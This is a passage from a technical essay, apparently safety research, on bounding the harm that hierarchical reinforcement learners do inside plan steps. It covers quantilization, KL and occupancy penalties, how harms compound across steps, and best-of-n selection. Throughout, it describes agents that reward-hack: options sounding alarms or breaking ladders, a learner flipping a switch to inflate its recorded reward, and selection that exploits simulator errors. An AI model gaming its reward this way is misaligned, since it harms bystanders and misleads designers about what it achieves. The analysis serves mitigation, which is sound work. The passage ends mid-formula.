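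Removing the reward for speed would not be enough either. Suppose a polite request succeeds within the time limit on 90 percent of attempts and the alarm succeeds on 99 percent. An option rewarded only for success would still learn to use the alarm.

The harm also begins before training ends. Leonetti and colleagues' agents chose actions at random 20 percent of the time. With three ways of opening the door, an option that explores this way, even while it still favors polite requests, sounds the alarm on average at least once in every 15 attempts, which is 67 times the operator's rate.

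A real option would also have far more than three ways to carry out its step. If it controls the motors, the screen and the loudspeaker directly, it could try behavior that no operator has shown, such as nudging the door with the robot's body. The density ratio is then infinite, and the operator's record provides no guarantee.

### Rewarding the step or the whole task

Some designers train an option only to complete its own step, while others let the return of the whole task shape it. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) gives the standard terms for what each kind of training can achieve. Its method, MAXQ, divides a task into subtasks, each with its own termination condition and, optionally, an additional reward.

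A policy is hierarchically optimal if no other policy that fits the division into subtasks earns more total reward. It is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask's own reward, given the policies of the smaller subtasks it uses. Recursive optimality is weaker because the best choice for one subtask can make the next one harder.

Dietterich's example is a robot that has to leave a room by either of two doors and then reach a goal in the next room. Each move earns a reward of −1. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one. If the robot starts 5 moves from the upper door and 3 from the lower, an option trained only to leave the room takes the lower door and reaches the goal in 3 + 6 = 9 moves, although the upper door would take 5 + 2 = 7. The designer can correct this by adding −2 to the reward for leaving by the upper door and −6 for the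 lower. The locally best policy is then also the best overall, but the designer has to know or guess these values. In his experiments, Dietterich used a simpler scheme that gave no penalty for ending a subtask in a desired state and a fixed penalty, such as −100, for ending it anywhere else.

In the door example, training on the step alone and training on the whole task both favor the alarm, since it saves time in the step and over the trip. They differ when behavior in one step affects later steps. Suppose the alarm annoys people so much that nobody helps at the next door, which delays the robot by 60 seconds. Training on the step alone still treats the alarm as taking 5 seconds. Over the whole trip, the alarm takes 65 seconds and repeated requests take 12, so whole-task training favors the requests. Whole-task training leads to better behavior here because the lost time reflects part of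 the harm.

Whole-task training can also make behavior worse. Suppose there is no alarm, but the robot can order everyone out of the corridor. This opens the door in 15 seconds and saves 25 seconds of careful driving afterwards. An option trained on the step alone isn't rewarded for those savings, so it learns to make repeated requests, which take 12 seconds. An option trained on the whole task learns to clear the corridor, which takes 3 seconds longer at the door but makes the whole trip 22 seconds shorter. The plan has no step for clearing corridors, and the planner did not evaluate it, but the learner can do it within the "open the door" step.

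Step-only training therefore still rewards the agent for reaching the listed effects quickly, even when this harms later steps. Whole-task training still rewards anything the agent does during a step that raises the final return. Neither penalizes harm that the reward doesn't measure or accounts for consequences after the trip ends. For example, students in the real building gradually stopped answering DARLING's robot, which hurt later trips.

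Some methods are designed to optimize the whole task. In *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, Parr and Russell have the programmer write partly specified machines that leave some choices open for learning. According to Dietterich, their algorithm converges to a hierarchically optimal policy. A designer can also decide for each step whether it should take account of later steps. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) notes that a programmer using MAXQ can make a subtask do this by giving it the relevant information. For example, a driving subtask that receives the final destination can pick the freeway exit that minimizes the total travel time.

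Giving each option as little information as possible might seem prudent, and MAXQ encourages it for efficiency. In a small taxi domain with 500 states, an option for driving to a given square can ignore where the passenger is. Dietterich sets out five conditions for leaving out such details safely. Leaving them out reduces the number of values the learner must store from 14,000 to 632, compared with 3,000 for a learner without subtasks.

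"Safely" here refers to reward. The conditions on rewards, transitions and the ending of subtasks ensure that the learner can still represent and find its recursively optimal policy. If a patient asleep behind a door affects neither the reward nor how the door opens, the patient counts as irrelevant. The designer may then withhold the patient's presence from the option, which therefore cannot open the door more quietly when the patient is there. Withholding information keeps an option from exploiting later steps, but it also prevents the option from taking such precautions.

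A variant of the taxi domain illustrates this with a harm that the reward does include. The taxi burns one unit of fuel per move and receives −20 if it runs out. The driving option would have to track fuel, because the penalty can arrive while it is driving. Dietterich avoids this by assigning the penalty to the top level, which decides when to refuel, so the driving option learns only from the −1 per move. This is harmless in his domain because the shortest route also burns the least fuel. But if some of the shortest routes used twice as much fuel, the option would still take them, and the top level could only send the taxi to refuel more often.

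### What an incomplete model adds

Guan and colleagues deliberately gave a learner faulty models. In their household task, a robot has to pick up a red key, recharge its battery, unlock a door and reach a spot behind it. They imagine a user whose model of this task has three errors. In the model, any key opens the door, when only the red one does. The model leaves out the battery. And in the model, the door is still ajar after the robot passes through it into the final room, when in fact the door closes by itself.

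Each error affects a learned step differently. An option trained to get a key fetches the nearest key, which is the wrong one. An option trained to open the door goes straight to it and opens it, leaving the robot with an empty battery. An option trained to pass through the door never finishes, because its two intended effects are never true at the same time.

The other two domains produced similar failures. In a version of Minecraft, the agent needed several pieces of wood to build a ladder, but in the model one piece was enough. The option for processing wood collected one piece and took the shortest path to the workshop. In a game modeled on Montezuma's Revenge, the agent could go downstairs by a ladder or a tube. The ladder broke after one use and the tube worked only downward, so the agent had to go down by the tube and save the ladder for the way back. The model did not include the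 tube or the state of the ladder. The option for going downstairs used the ladder because it was closer, which destroyed the only way back up.

The researchers ran every method ten times in each setting. They compared their own method with learners that trained one option per symbolic action or one per intermediate goal, all of which failed every task. The experiments are good evidence that a symbolic step leaves real freedom in how to carry it out, and that trained learners use this freedom to complete the step in the easiest way. The problem was easy to notice here because each shortcut caused the task to fail. If the robot had instead disturbed someone on its way to the right key, the success rate would have been the same.

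Their remedy starts with landmarks, which are facts that every plan must make true at some point, such as "the robot has a key" or "the door is open". For each landmark *f*, the learner trains several options that should end in different real situations. An option *z* that ends in state *s* receives

$$R_f(s) = \begin{cases} 1 + \alpha \log p(z \mid s) & \text{if } f \text{ is true in } s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

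Here *p*(*z* | *s*) is the probability that the agent was running option *z*, given that it ended up in *s*, and α is a small positive weight. If no other option ends in *s*, the probability is 1 and the logarithm is 0, so the option keeps the full reward. If other options often end there too, the reward is lower, though always above zero. The options therefore spread out over the situations in which the landmark is true. For example, if the landmark is "the door is open", one option ends with a charged battery and another with an empty one. A controller then learns which option to use for each landmark, and is rewarded only for completing the task.

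This method completed all the tasks with high success rates. It also produces a list of different situations that the model treats as the same, which is useful for judging mildness. A designer could inspect that list and remove the bad ones. The method itself doesn't remove them, because the controller selects whatever leads to success. Its options also differ only in where they end, so an alarm that stops before the door opens might never appear as a separate entry. Training also encourages the options to reach every situation in which the landmark is true, including any harmful ones.

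The household experiments also show what happens when steps are too coarse. In one version, the user described only two actions, passing through the door and going to the destination. The model omitted the locked door and the need to recharge, so the learner had to work out how to handle both within its steps. In the extreme case, the model has one action with the effect "the robot is in the target room". The plan then has a single step, and the option for that step is an ordinary reinforcement learner restricted only by the goal.

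A coarser model usually has fewer plans, but it leaves the learner more choice within each step, so the number of plans is a misleading measure of the learner's freedom. For example, if a designer merges the steps "approach the door", "open the door" and "go through the door" into one learned step, the plan no longer constrains how the learner gets through the door.

Guan and colleagues require only two things of a model. The goal facts must be true only in states where the task is complete, and in at least one successful run, the facts must become true in the order that some plan predicts. These requirements are sensible for a learner that needs hints, and Guan and colleagues rightly treat the permissiveness as a strength. But a model can meet them and be good enough to guide the learner to success while placing almost no limit on how the learner gets there.

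A more detailed model narrows the agent's freedom but rarely removes it. In PEORL's door example, Yang and colleagues break the step "activate" into gripping the knob and turning it, but the agent still has to choose how hard to grip. A designer worried about the alarm could add the fact "the alarm is sounding" and list it as static. Under SPOTTER's test, an option that sounds the alarm and switches it off before the step ends would still pass, so the rule that static facts stay unchanged has to apply at every moment of the step.

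Even the preconditions have a different meaning when the agent writes part of the model itself. A designer may include a precondition because an action would be inappropriate without it. SPOTTER derives a learned action's preconditions from the situations in which the action's policy has a high value, meaning that it reliably reaches its goal. These preconditions describe where the action works, which may include situations where nobody would want the agent to use it.

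### When short steps are safe enough

A plan step gives a learner much less room to optimize than a whole task does. Opening a door, for example, takes seconds and has a local goal. The designer can also restrict the means. In the taxi domain, the driving subtask can use only the four movements, so training cannot make it drop a passenger in the wrong place. An option trained on its step alone also gains nothing from resources or influence that would help only after the step ends, which removes one of the usual reasons for expecting optimization to produce elaborate schemes.

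DARLING's robot fits this defense well because people wrote its lower-level behavior. It waits 30 seconds at a door and 60 seconds for an answer about a missing person. It asks a set question, and people answer by pressing a button on its screen. Steps like these can be a nuisance, but it is hard to see how they could cause much more harm than that.

For learned steps, we can turn the defense into a bound. If a step lasts at most *T* seconds and does at most *h* units of harm per second, and the harm stops when the step does, then

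$$\text{unknown cost of the step} \le hT.$$

With a limit of 30 seconds and at most 0.1 units of cost per second, the total cost is never more than 3, however hard the learner optimizes. This bound requires no base policy or density ratio, but it does require a reason to believe the value of *h*, such as the robot being light, slow and quiet.

Time is the less important of the two factors. The alarm does 100 units of harm in 5 seconds, and a single push can break a door in less than a second. A tighter deadline can even make matters worse. If the designer allows only 10 seconds per door, neither kind of request is fast enough, and the alarm is the only way to succeed. Disconnecting the alarm works much better, because the learner then settles on repeated requests, which do 1 unit of harm and have a density ratio of about 10.

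The bound also fails if the harm outlasts the step. The agent in the game needed only a moment to break the ladder, but the ladder stayed broken. People can also extend a step's effects. A robot with no arm can persuade a passer-by to prop open a fire door, which may then stay open all night. A fixed request on a screen limits this risk, while an option that composes its own messages could have far more influence in the same 30 seconds.

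Some steps are long. A learned option runs until its effects hold, so if an effect is impossible, like the door that should have stayed ajar, the option keeps running until something else stops it. Short steps can also repeat endlessly. Dietterich describes a version of his two-room task in which the robot can also move west and the subtask for the second room counts as finished when the robot leaves that room. From most positions, the robot finishes fastest by going back through a door. It then moves between the rooms forever, completing each subtask as quickly as possible.

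The local goal protects against long-range pressure only if the training is local too. An option rewarded partly for the return of the whole task can use its few seconds to do something that raises that return much later, as in the example of clearing the corridor. A designer who relies on short steps therefore has to know how the options were trained and how much harm a single execution of each could do at worst, including lasting damage. If the robot opens ten doors on a trip, that harm has to be small enough to accept ten times.

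## How small freedoms add up over a whole plan

A limit on each step of a plan gives us a limit on the whole plan only if we know how the harms of different steps combine. Some harms add up from step to step. Others happen only when several steps go a certain way, and a learner can make these far more frequent while staying within its limit at every step.

### Harms that add and harms that need a combination

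Suppose the office robot passes five fire doors on a trip. The trusted operator behind the base policy usually closes each door but leaves it open one time in ten, independently of the others, which is quicker. A robot that quantilizes at each door separately, with *q* = 0.1, draws from the quickest tenth of the operator's behavior, so it leaves all five open.

Every open door wastes one unit of heat. The operator wastes half a unit per trip on average and the robot wastes five, which is ten times as much. This harm is a sum of one cost per step, so the bound for a single choice applies to each term:

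$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_Q[c_t] \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c_t] = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

The factor does not depend on the number of steps *T*, so it is still ten for a plan with 50 doors. Taylor considers this setting, in which the decisions are independent and their costs add.

Open doors also let smoke through. If smoke from the kitchen can reach the stairwell only when all five doors are open, the operator leaves the stairwell unprotected on one trip in 100,000 (0.1⁵). The robot does so on every trip. For a harm that depends on the whole sequence of choices, the ratios multiply:

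$$\frac{Q(b_1,\dots,b_T)}{D(b_1,\dots,b_T)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{Q_t(b_t)}{D_t(b_t)} \;\le\; \left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{T}.$$

With five steps at *q* = 0.1, the bound is therefore a factor of 10 for wasted heat and 100,000 for smoke, although the robot behaves identically in both cases. Many harms lie in between. If smoke needed only two particular doors to be open, the factor would be 100. In general, if the harm is a sum of parts that each depend on at most *m* of the steps, the factor is (1/*q*)^*m*. A designer who wants to limit each step separately should ask how many choices must combine to cause serious harm.

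Taylor gives the extreme case of a trading program that buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer happens to record each trade as a 0 or a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as software. If the base policy trades by tossing a coin, no single trade can have a density ratio above 2. But the trades together could form the code of a dangerous AI, which the coin would produce with probability 1 in 2^1,000,000. This scenario is very unlikely in practice, but it shows that no limit on single trades, short of plain imitation, rules out such an outcome.

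To keep the factor at 10 for every kind of harm, the designer must limit the trip as a whole. Dividing the allowance evenly over five steps gives each step a *q* of 0.1^(1/5), or about 0.63, so the robot may avoid only the slowest 37 percent of the operator's behavior at each door. An even split also wastes some of the allowance. For example, a trip might have two steps, with the base policy's score on each distributed evenly between 0 and 1.

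| Rule | Average total score | Largest density ratio over the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1.00 | 1 |
| Top 35% at each step | 1.65 | 8 |
| Top 12.5% of whole trips | 1.67 | 8 |
| Top 12.5% at each step | 1.88 | 64 |

The last rule looks best by score, and someone who inspected a single step would describe it as having a ratio of 8.

### Why the KL divergence can stay small

The KL divergence adds over steps. The total for a trip is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the situations that the learner gets into:

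$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{trip}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,D(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\big].$$

For the robot at the fire doors, adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the factors of 10. Each door contributes log 10, or 2.3 nats, and the total of 11.5 nats is the logarithm of 100,000.

A learner that departs from the base policy only occasionally can have a small divergence over a whole trip but a very large density ratio on some trips. Suppose that at each of five doors there is an action that the base policy takes once in 1,000 times and the learner takes 2 percent of the time. The divergence is about 0.04 nats per door, or 0.2 nats for the trip, which most designers would consider negligible. The density ratio for the rare action is 20 at each door, so for a trip on which the learner takes it every time, the ratio is 20⁵, or 3.2 million.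 The learner makes such a trip only about three times in a billion, so these trips matter only if the result would be a catastrophe.

### Measuring states instead of steps

So far each step has been independent of the others, but in a real building the choice at one junction determines which doors come next. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) deals with a form of quantilization that allows for this dependence, in Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. The unknown cost becomes an unknown penalty on states, which the robot incurs for every moment it spends in a bad one. As before, the penalty is never negative and averages at most *k* under the base policy.

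Let *d*<sub>π</sub>(*s*) be the share of time that policy π spends in state *s* (with discounting, earlier moments count for more). A quantilal policy is one that maximizes

$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,R(s) \;-\; k \cdot \max_s \frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_{\text{base}}(s)}.$$

The second term is the worst-case penalty. As with a single choice, the worst case puts the entire penalty where the ratio is largest. The penalty therefore depends on the largest ratio of time spent in a state, and the ratios of individual actions matter only through their effect on that ratio.

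A corridor with five junctions shows how far the two can differ. At each junction, the base policy goes straight with probability 1/4 and otherwise turns into a side room, where the robot waits until the trip's time runs out. The learner always goes straight, so its density ratio for that choice is 4 at every junction.

| Position | Base policy gets there | Learner gets there | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
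| Start | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Past junction 1 | 25% | 100% | 4 |
| Past junction 2 | 6.3% | 100% | 16 |
| Past junction 3 | 1.6% | 100% | 64 |
| Past junction 4 | 0.39% | 100% | 256 |
| Past junction 5 | 0.098% | 100% | 1,024 |

If a robot does harm in the room at the far end, the learner does 1,024 times as much harm as the base policy. To keep that ratio no higher than 20, the learner can go to the end on at most 20 of every 1,024 trips, or about 2 percent.

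Suppose instead that every side passage rejoins the corridor before the next junction. The base policy takes each side passage a quarter of the time, and the learner always does. The ratio for the whole sequence of choices is still 1,024, so counting choices alone would not distinguish this building from the previous one. But the robot is in each passage only four times as often as under the base policy, and everywhere else at most as often. If the harm depends only on where the robot is, expected harm therefore increases by a factor of at most 4.

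The measure also covers combinations such as the five fire doors, if each state records which doors are open. "All five open" is then a single state, and its ratio is 100,000. If a state records only the robot's position, no penalty on states can express the harm, and the guarantee doesn't cover it. The designer of a plan-restricted learner should therefore calculate the ratios over detailed real states, since the symbolic states of a domain model may omit the facts that combine to cause harm.

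An ordinary quantilizer samples from a top fraction of behaviors, but a learner that quantilizes over states cannot sample states directly. It can reach the far end of a corridor only by walking down it, so it cannot visit states in whatever proportions it wants. A quantilal policy may also have to choose at random, which an ordinary optimal policy never needs to do. Even so, Kosoy shows that an exact quantilal policy can be found in polynomial time when the discounting is geometric (with a fixed discount factor, as in the return), so quantilizing over states is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. However, the calculation requires the transition probabilities, and a plan-restricted learner uses trial and error because it does not have them.

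### Does it help in practice?

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares penalties on actions with penalties on occupancy measures. One task was a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, in which the learner decides how much insulin to give. The true reward is the patient's health, and the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each decision stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose typically drifted far outside the healthy range. Each small reduction is harmless by itself, but its effect on the patient's state carries over to the next decision.

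The results for that task, in thousands of points of true reward, were as follows.

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 |
| Base policy, no training | −72.6 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| KL penalty on states and actions visited | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions visited | −47.6 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

The action penalty prevented disaster but did not improve on the base policy, while both occupancy penalties achieved most of what training on the true reward did. These results are medians of five runs at the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a designer could not identify without measuring the true reward. The occupancy penalties had a smaller advantage in a traffic simulator, where penalizing actions also worked well and a chi-squared penalty on states alone barely improved on the base policy. Laidlaw and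 colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can guarantee an improvement in true reward in general. Chatbots that give a single answer are an exception, because they act only once and the two kinds of penalty are then the same. The researchers expect the difference to matter once language models act over many turns or use tools.

The chi-squared divergence is the average density ratio under the learner, minus 1. It grows exponentially with the log ratio, while KL grows only linearly. For the learner described earlier that picks a one-in-a-billion behavior 1 percent of the time, the KL divergence is 0.15 nats and the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000. Bounding the chi-squared divergence still doesn't cap the largest ratio, but it limits rare extremes much more tightly than bounding KL does.

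It also comes with a guarantee of a different kind, which requires the proxy and the true reward to have a correlation *r* > 0 under the base policy. If we measure each reward in its own standard deviations under the base policy, then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

When *r* = 0.8, a learner with a chi-squared divergence of 4 that raises the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations is certain to raise the true reward by at least 0.375. In the first corridor, a ratio of 4 at each junction gives the learner a divergence of about 227. This makes the guarantee nearly useless, because the learner would have to raise the proxy by more than 9 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any true gain.

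Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, are more pessimistic about occupancy penalties. In four small grid worlds, they compared a pretrained policy, a policy that exploited the reward, and a policy trained on the true reward. They tested whether any penalty strength would rank the policy trained on the true reward first. For one type of policy, such a strength existed in all ten runs in one world but in none of the ten runs in each of the other three. For another type, it existed in between 0 and 60 percent of runs, depending on the world and the divergence. A penalty strong enough to exclude an exploit can also exclude real improvement if the exploit earns enough reward or is close enough to the reference policy.

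The test compares three finished policies and doesn't train a learner under the penalty. But it favors the penalty in another way, because its strength is chosen separately for each run, with knowledge of which policy is the good one. Both groups tested the occupancy penalty in a tomato-watering world, where it did well for Laidlaw's group and poorly for Opryshko's. These results don't contradict each other, since the groups used different base policies and exploits, but a designer can't assume that success in one task will carry over to another. Neither group tested a cap on the largest ratio, which would still bound the unknown cost even where it left no room for improvement.

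### How one step sets up the next

A plan step can end in any of the many real situations that satisfy its effects, and the next step begins there. Earlier steps therefore affect even harms that occur within a single later step. Suppose the operator's first step ends in a ward of sleeping patients on one trip in ten and in an empty hall on the rest. In the ward, the operator's second step is noisy enough to wake somebody one time in ten, so the operator wakes somebody on one trip in 100. If the ward is the quickest way and noise is the quickest method, a robot that quantilizes each step at 0.1 wakes somebody on every trip. That is 100 times as often as the operator, even though the harm occurs entirely within the second step, because the first step determines how often the second begins in the ward.

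When steps affect each other, the harm at step *t* is at most (1/*q*)^*t* times the base policy's harm at that step. The smaller factor of 1/*q* for harms that add up across steps holds only if no step changes the situation in which later steps start.

An option trained on the return of the whole task can also use its step to set up a later exploit. In one of the grid worlds that Opryshko and colleagues used, the agent earns 1 point per time step for a diamond and loses 1 for a rock. Flipping a switch changes the recorded reward for rocks to 10, though the designer still wants diamonds. Without safeguards, a learner that maximized the recorded reward exploited the switch. If a plan for this world had a step "cross the room", an option trained only to cross it would gain no reward by flipping the switch, but one trained on the whole return would learn to flip it on the way.

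The modified robot arm task has an exploit that takes many small choices in a row, though no single frame of it looks unusual. The arm is meant to reach a target, but it also receives 50 points if its tip stays within a small region for 15 consecutive frames. Random movements almost never do this. The standard learner consistently found the bonus, typically when an episode's target happened to lie inside the region, so that the intended task brought the arm there and held it in place.

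### How the sanctioned set grows

All these factors assume a fixed set of permitted behaviors. DARLING's set grows whenever an unpredicted state triggers replanning, and the added actions remain available on later trips where nothing unexpected happens. Each replan also sets a new length limit. Suppose μ = 1.5 and the shortest plan has four steps, so the limit is six. After three steps, the robot reaches an unpredicted state from which the shortest plan takes six more. The new limit is nine, so the whole trip can take 12 steps, twice the original limit.

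A few extra actions can add many routes. If a trip passes through ten states with two listed actions each, the learner has up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to complete it. One more action in each state raises the maximum to 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The extra actions are added where the model has just proved wrong, so its list of permitted actions deserves the least trust there.

A learner can even come to rely on events its model didn't predict. When nobody opens a door, the state differs from the model's prediction and DARLING replans. Suppose the new plans include a shortcut through a kitchen that the original plans excluded. The learner's estimate for asking at the shut door includes the reward that follows, so it rises if the shortcut saves more than the 30 seconds lost at the door. The robot would then learn to ask there so that it could go through the kitchen. Leonetti and colleagues don't report any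 such behavior, and their reward for speed penalizes the delay from failed requests, but nothing in the way DARLING adds actions prevents it.

Removing actions can have equally large effects. In the grid experiment, the unrestricted learner needed eight random moves north in a row to discover the new route, while the DARLING agent, which could not turn back, needed only one. With 20 percent exploration and four directions available, the unrestricted learner had a 5 percent chance of making each move and about a 4 in 100 billion chance of making all eight. The DARLING agent was therefore at most 20 times as likely to make each move, and at most about 26 billion times as likely to make all eight. The route led to something better, but the arithmetic would be the same if it had led to something worse.

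Feedback to the planner can also change the learner's choice, and the effect depends on what the planner receives. Leonetti and colleagues tested agents that only planned, but remembered their last *n* observations of the door and gave the planner the door's most likely state. The agent with a memory of one found the door closed in the first episode, planned around the wall, and never saw the door again. The agent with a memory of 500 assumed the door was open until its memory was full. The door had been closed in about 58 percent of the first 500 episodes, so the agent then switched to a worse route, even though by then the door was closed in only about 17 percent of episodes. This feedback can make an agent perform badly, but it does not select plans for their reward.

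Feeding learned returns back to the planner, as PEORL does, is a way of selecting plans. If the planner proposes ten new plans in each of 20 rounds and the agent keeps the best of all, it has chosen one plan out of 200. That plan is then 200 times as likely as under a base policy that picks evenly among them, even though the agent follows only one plan at a time. Quantilizing a step at 0.1 can make a particular choice within it ten times as likely, which multiplies to 100,000 over five steps. A harm that needs a particular plan and a particular choice at every step can therefore become 200 × 100,000, or 20 million, times as likely.

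Checking updates one at a time has the same weakness as limiting steps one at a time. Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that checks each new piece of experience that differs from what the learner expected. The method predicts how the learner would behave after training with and without that experience, scores both predicted policies using the learner's current estimate of the return, and rejects the experience if including it lowers the score. If the return estimates are wrong by at most ε, accepting an experience makes the predicted policy at most 2ε worse. This guarantee covers each acceptance separately, so it puts no useful limit on the combined effect of a thousand acceptances.

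### What to count and log

A designer needs fully detailed records of whole trips to see any of this. A list of completed plan steps would show that the agent passed five doors, but not that all five are still open.

| What to log | What to calculate | What would be a warning |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's and the base policy's probability for each choice | The sum of the log ratios over each trip, and its maximum over all trips | A high maximum with a low average |
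| The full state at the start and end of every step | The share of time in each state, divided by the base policy's share | A ratio that grows from step to step, or a state the base policy never visits |
| Every replan, with the state that triggered it and the action before it | States and actions added so far, compared with the first partial policy | Steady growth, or one action that precedes many replans |
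| Every plan the planner has proposed, and the returns it received | The number of distinct plans compared by reward | A total far above the number of plans active at any one time |

For the grid, the third row's baseline would be 53 reachable squares and 106 available moves. If the log later shows 80 squares and 200 moves, any bound calculated from the original set is out of date.

The ratios for states are the hardest to obtain because a large task has too many states to count one by one. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the learner's states and actions from the base policy's, and estimate the log ratio from its output. The estimate is least reliable where there is little data from the base policy. The far end of the corridor would appear in about one in 1,000 recorded trips of the base policy, so a designer with 1,000 recordings could easily have one visit to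 it, or none. If there are none, the designer should log the ratio as unknown instead of using the network's estimate.

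## Limiting optimization inside the steps, and testing the result

A designer can use logs to see how far a learner has moved from its base policy, but to stop it from moving further, the designer must limit what training can change inside each plan step. The designer can leave the steps untrained, pick from sampled executions instead of maximizing, penalize unusual states, shorten the learner's horizon, or list what a step must leave unchanged.

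### Freezing the skills

People can write the behavior inside each step by hand, as they did for DARLING's robot, or train it once to imitate demonstrations and then keep it fixed. The learner then only chooses which step to take next.

This restores the guarantee that comes from counting plans, because the same skills carry out a plan whether the learner or the base policy chose it. In the door example, a robot that copies the operator exactly averages 19.2 seconds per door and has the same average unknown cost as the operator, 0.199.

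Such a robot never gets better at opening doors, and it keeps whatever faults the skill had when training stopped. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how large those faults can be, using π0.5, a robot controller that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. In simulation, π0.5 attempted 60 tasks with safety rules about how to grasp objects and avoid obstacles and human hands. With no further optimization, it completed 43.8 percent of episodes safely and broke a rule in 10.3 percent.

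A frozen skill can also do more harm than before if the learner uses it in different situations. For example, a noisy way of opening doors does more harm in a ward full of sleeping patients. In the logs, the harm per execution would stay the same within each kind of situation, but the mix of situations would change.

Limiting a learner to a few fixed choices doesn't protect against reward hacking if one of the choices is bad but scores well. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a paper on reward hacking, demonstrates this with an exact numerical example. It compares a free optimizer, which can reshape the whole distribution of outputs, with a bounded one, which can only choose from a bounded family of ways to condition that distribution. The base distribution has a true reward of 0.31. With one proxy, the free optimizer's true reward rises to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40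 under stronger optimization, while the bounded optimizer's ends at 0.60. With another proxy, whose error lies close to ordinary behavior, the bounded optimizer reaches a proxy reward of 0.87 but a true reward of only 0.04. A learner that picks among frozen steps is in the same position as the bounded optimizer.

### Choosing among sampled executions

A designer who wants some improvement on the operator can quantilize inside the step. With *q* = 0.1, the robot draws from the quickest tenth of the operator's ways of opening a door. The alarm (0.1 percent) and repeated requests (9.9 percent) fill that tenth exactly, so each becomes ten times as likely:

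$$\text{time} = 0.99 \times 12 + 0.01 \times 5 \approx 11.9 \text{ s}, \qquad \text{unknown cost} = 0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 100 = 1.99.$$

The cost is ten times the operator's average, as the bound allows.

A common approximation is best-of-*n* sampling, in which the agent draws *n* executions from the base policy, scores them, and carries out the one with the highest score. It can choose a behavior only if that behavior is among the *n* draws, and the chance of this is at most *n* times the behavior's base probability:

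$$P(\text{choose } b) \le n\,D(b).$$

Best-of-10 therefore has the same cap on the density ratio as a 0.1-quantilizer. It earns less proxy reward than the quantilizer because in 35 percent of cases all ten draws are polite requests, so the robot has nothing quicker to choose. The last column below adds time and cost, again treating one unit of cost as one second.

| Rule at the door | Average time | Average unknown cost | Total |
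|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the operator | 19.2 s | 0.2 | 19.4 |
| Best of 10 | 14.7 s | 1.6 | 16.4 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 11.9 s | 2.0 | 13.9 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 11.3 s | 10.9 | 22.2 |
| Maximizer | 5.0 s | 100.0 | 105.0 |

The 0.1-quantilizer does so well because its cut-off happens to fall just below repeated requests. A designer who didn't know the costs could just as easily have chosen 0.01, which saves another 0.6 seconds and adds almost 9 units of harm.

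Best-of-*n* is easy to build because it needs no training, but there is no standard way to train a network to be a quantilizer. A proponent of a different safety method, training AIs to be risk-averse, calls this an open problem in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization. Carey trained on only the top fraction of the demonstrations, which leaves very little data when *q* is small. He also notes that researchers working on planning with learned world models had independently rediscovered quantilization, though without much analysis of why it works.

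Best-of-*n* is difficult to apply because the agent has to score executions before carrying one out. A robot can't ask a passer-by for help in ten different ways and then keep the best attempt. It needs a simulator or some other predictor, which introduces a new problem because selection can favor attempts that the predictor mistakenly rates highly.

Khattar and colleagues introduced such mistakes deliberately. Their system sampled up to 75 short sequences of movements from π0.5, used a simulator to predict the result of each, and chose the one with the best average of its scores for safety and progress on the task. They either added errors of about 10 centimeters to the predicted positions of objects or made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. They then scored each chosen sequence again in an accurate simulator.

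Averaged over all the tasks and types of error, choosing from 75 candidates still helped a little. Safe completion rose from 43.8 to 47.0 percent, and episodes with violations fell from 10.3 to 9.1 percent. With an accurate simulator, violations fell to 4.5 percent, so simulator errors removed most of the safety benefit. In some groups of tasks, more candidates worsened the results. On the hardest tasks involving people, with an arm that responded too strongly in the simulator, safe completion fell from 82 to 70 percent and violations rose from 10 to 18 percent when the number of candidates increased from 30 to 75. This is weaker evidence than the overall averages, because each figure comes from 50 episodes and the researchers picked out groups that showed the effect.

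The 1/*q* guarantee doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy. Even if the scores are meaningless, best-of-75 can't choose a movement more than 75 times as often as the base policy does. But the robot in this study chose again after every five control steps, up to 40 times per episode, so a harm that depends on the whole sequence of choices could become up to 75⁴⁰, or about 10⁷⁵, times as likely as under the base policy. A designer who relies on the guarantee should sample complete executions of a step, or complete trips, and keep *n* small.

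The clearest sign of failure is a predicted score that keeps rising with *n* while the measured result does not. When the robot had to place a frying pan, increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 75 raised the average predicted reward from 0.12 to 0.20, but the accurate reward of the same movements stayed near zero and fell slightly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways the true reward can change as selection gets stronger: it can improve steadily, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline from the start. Distinguishing these patterns requires testing more than one value of *n*.

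Less strict selection can help. In soft best-of-*n*, the agent chooses candidate *i* with a probability proportional to

$$e^{\beta \hat R_i/\sigma},$$

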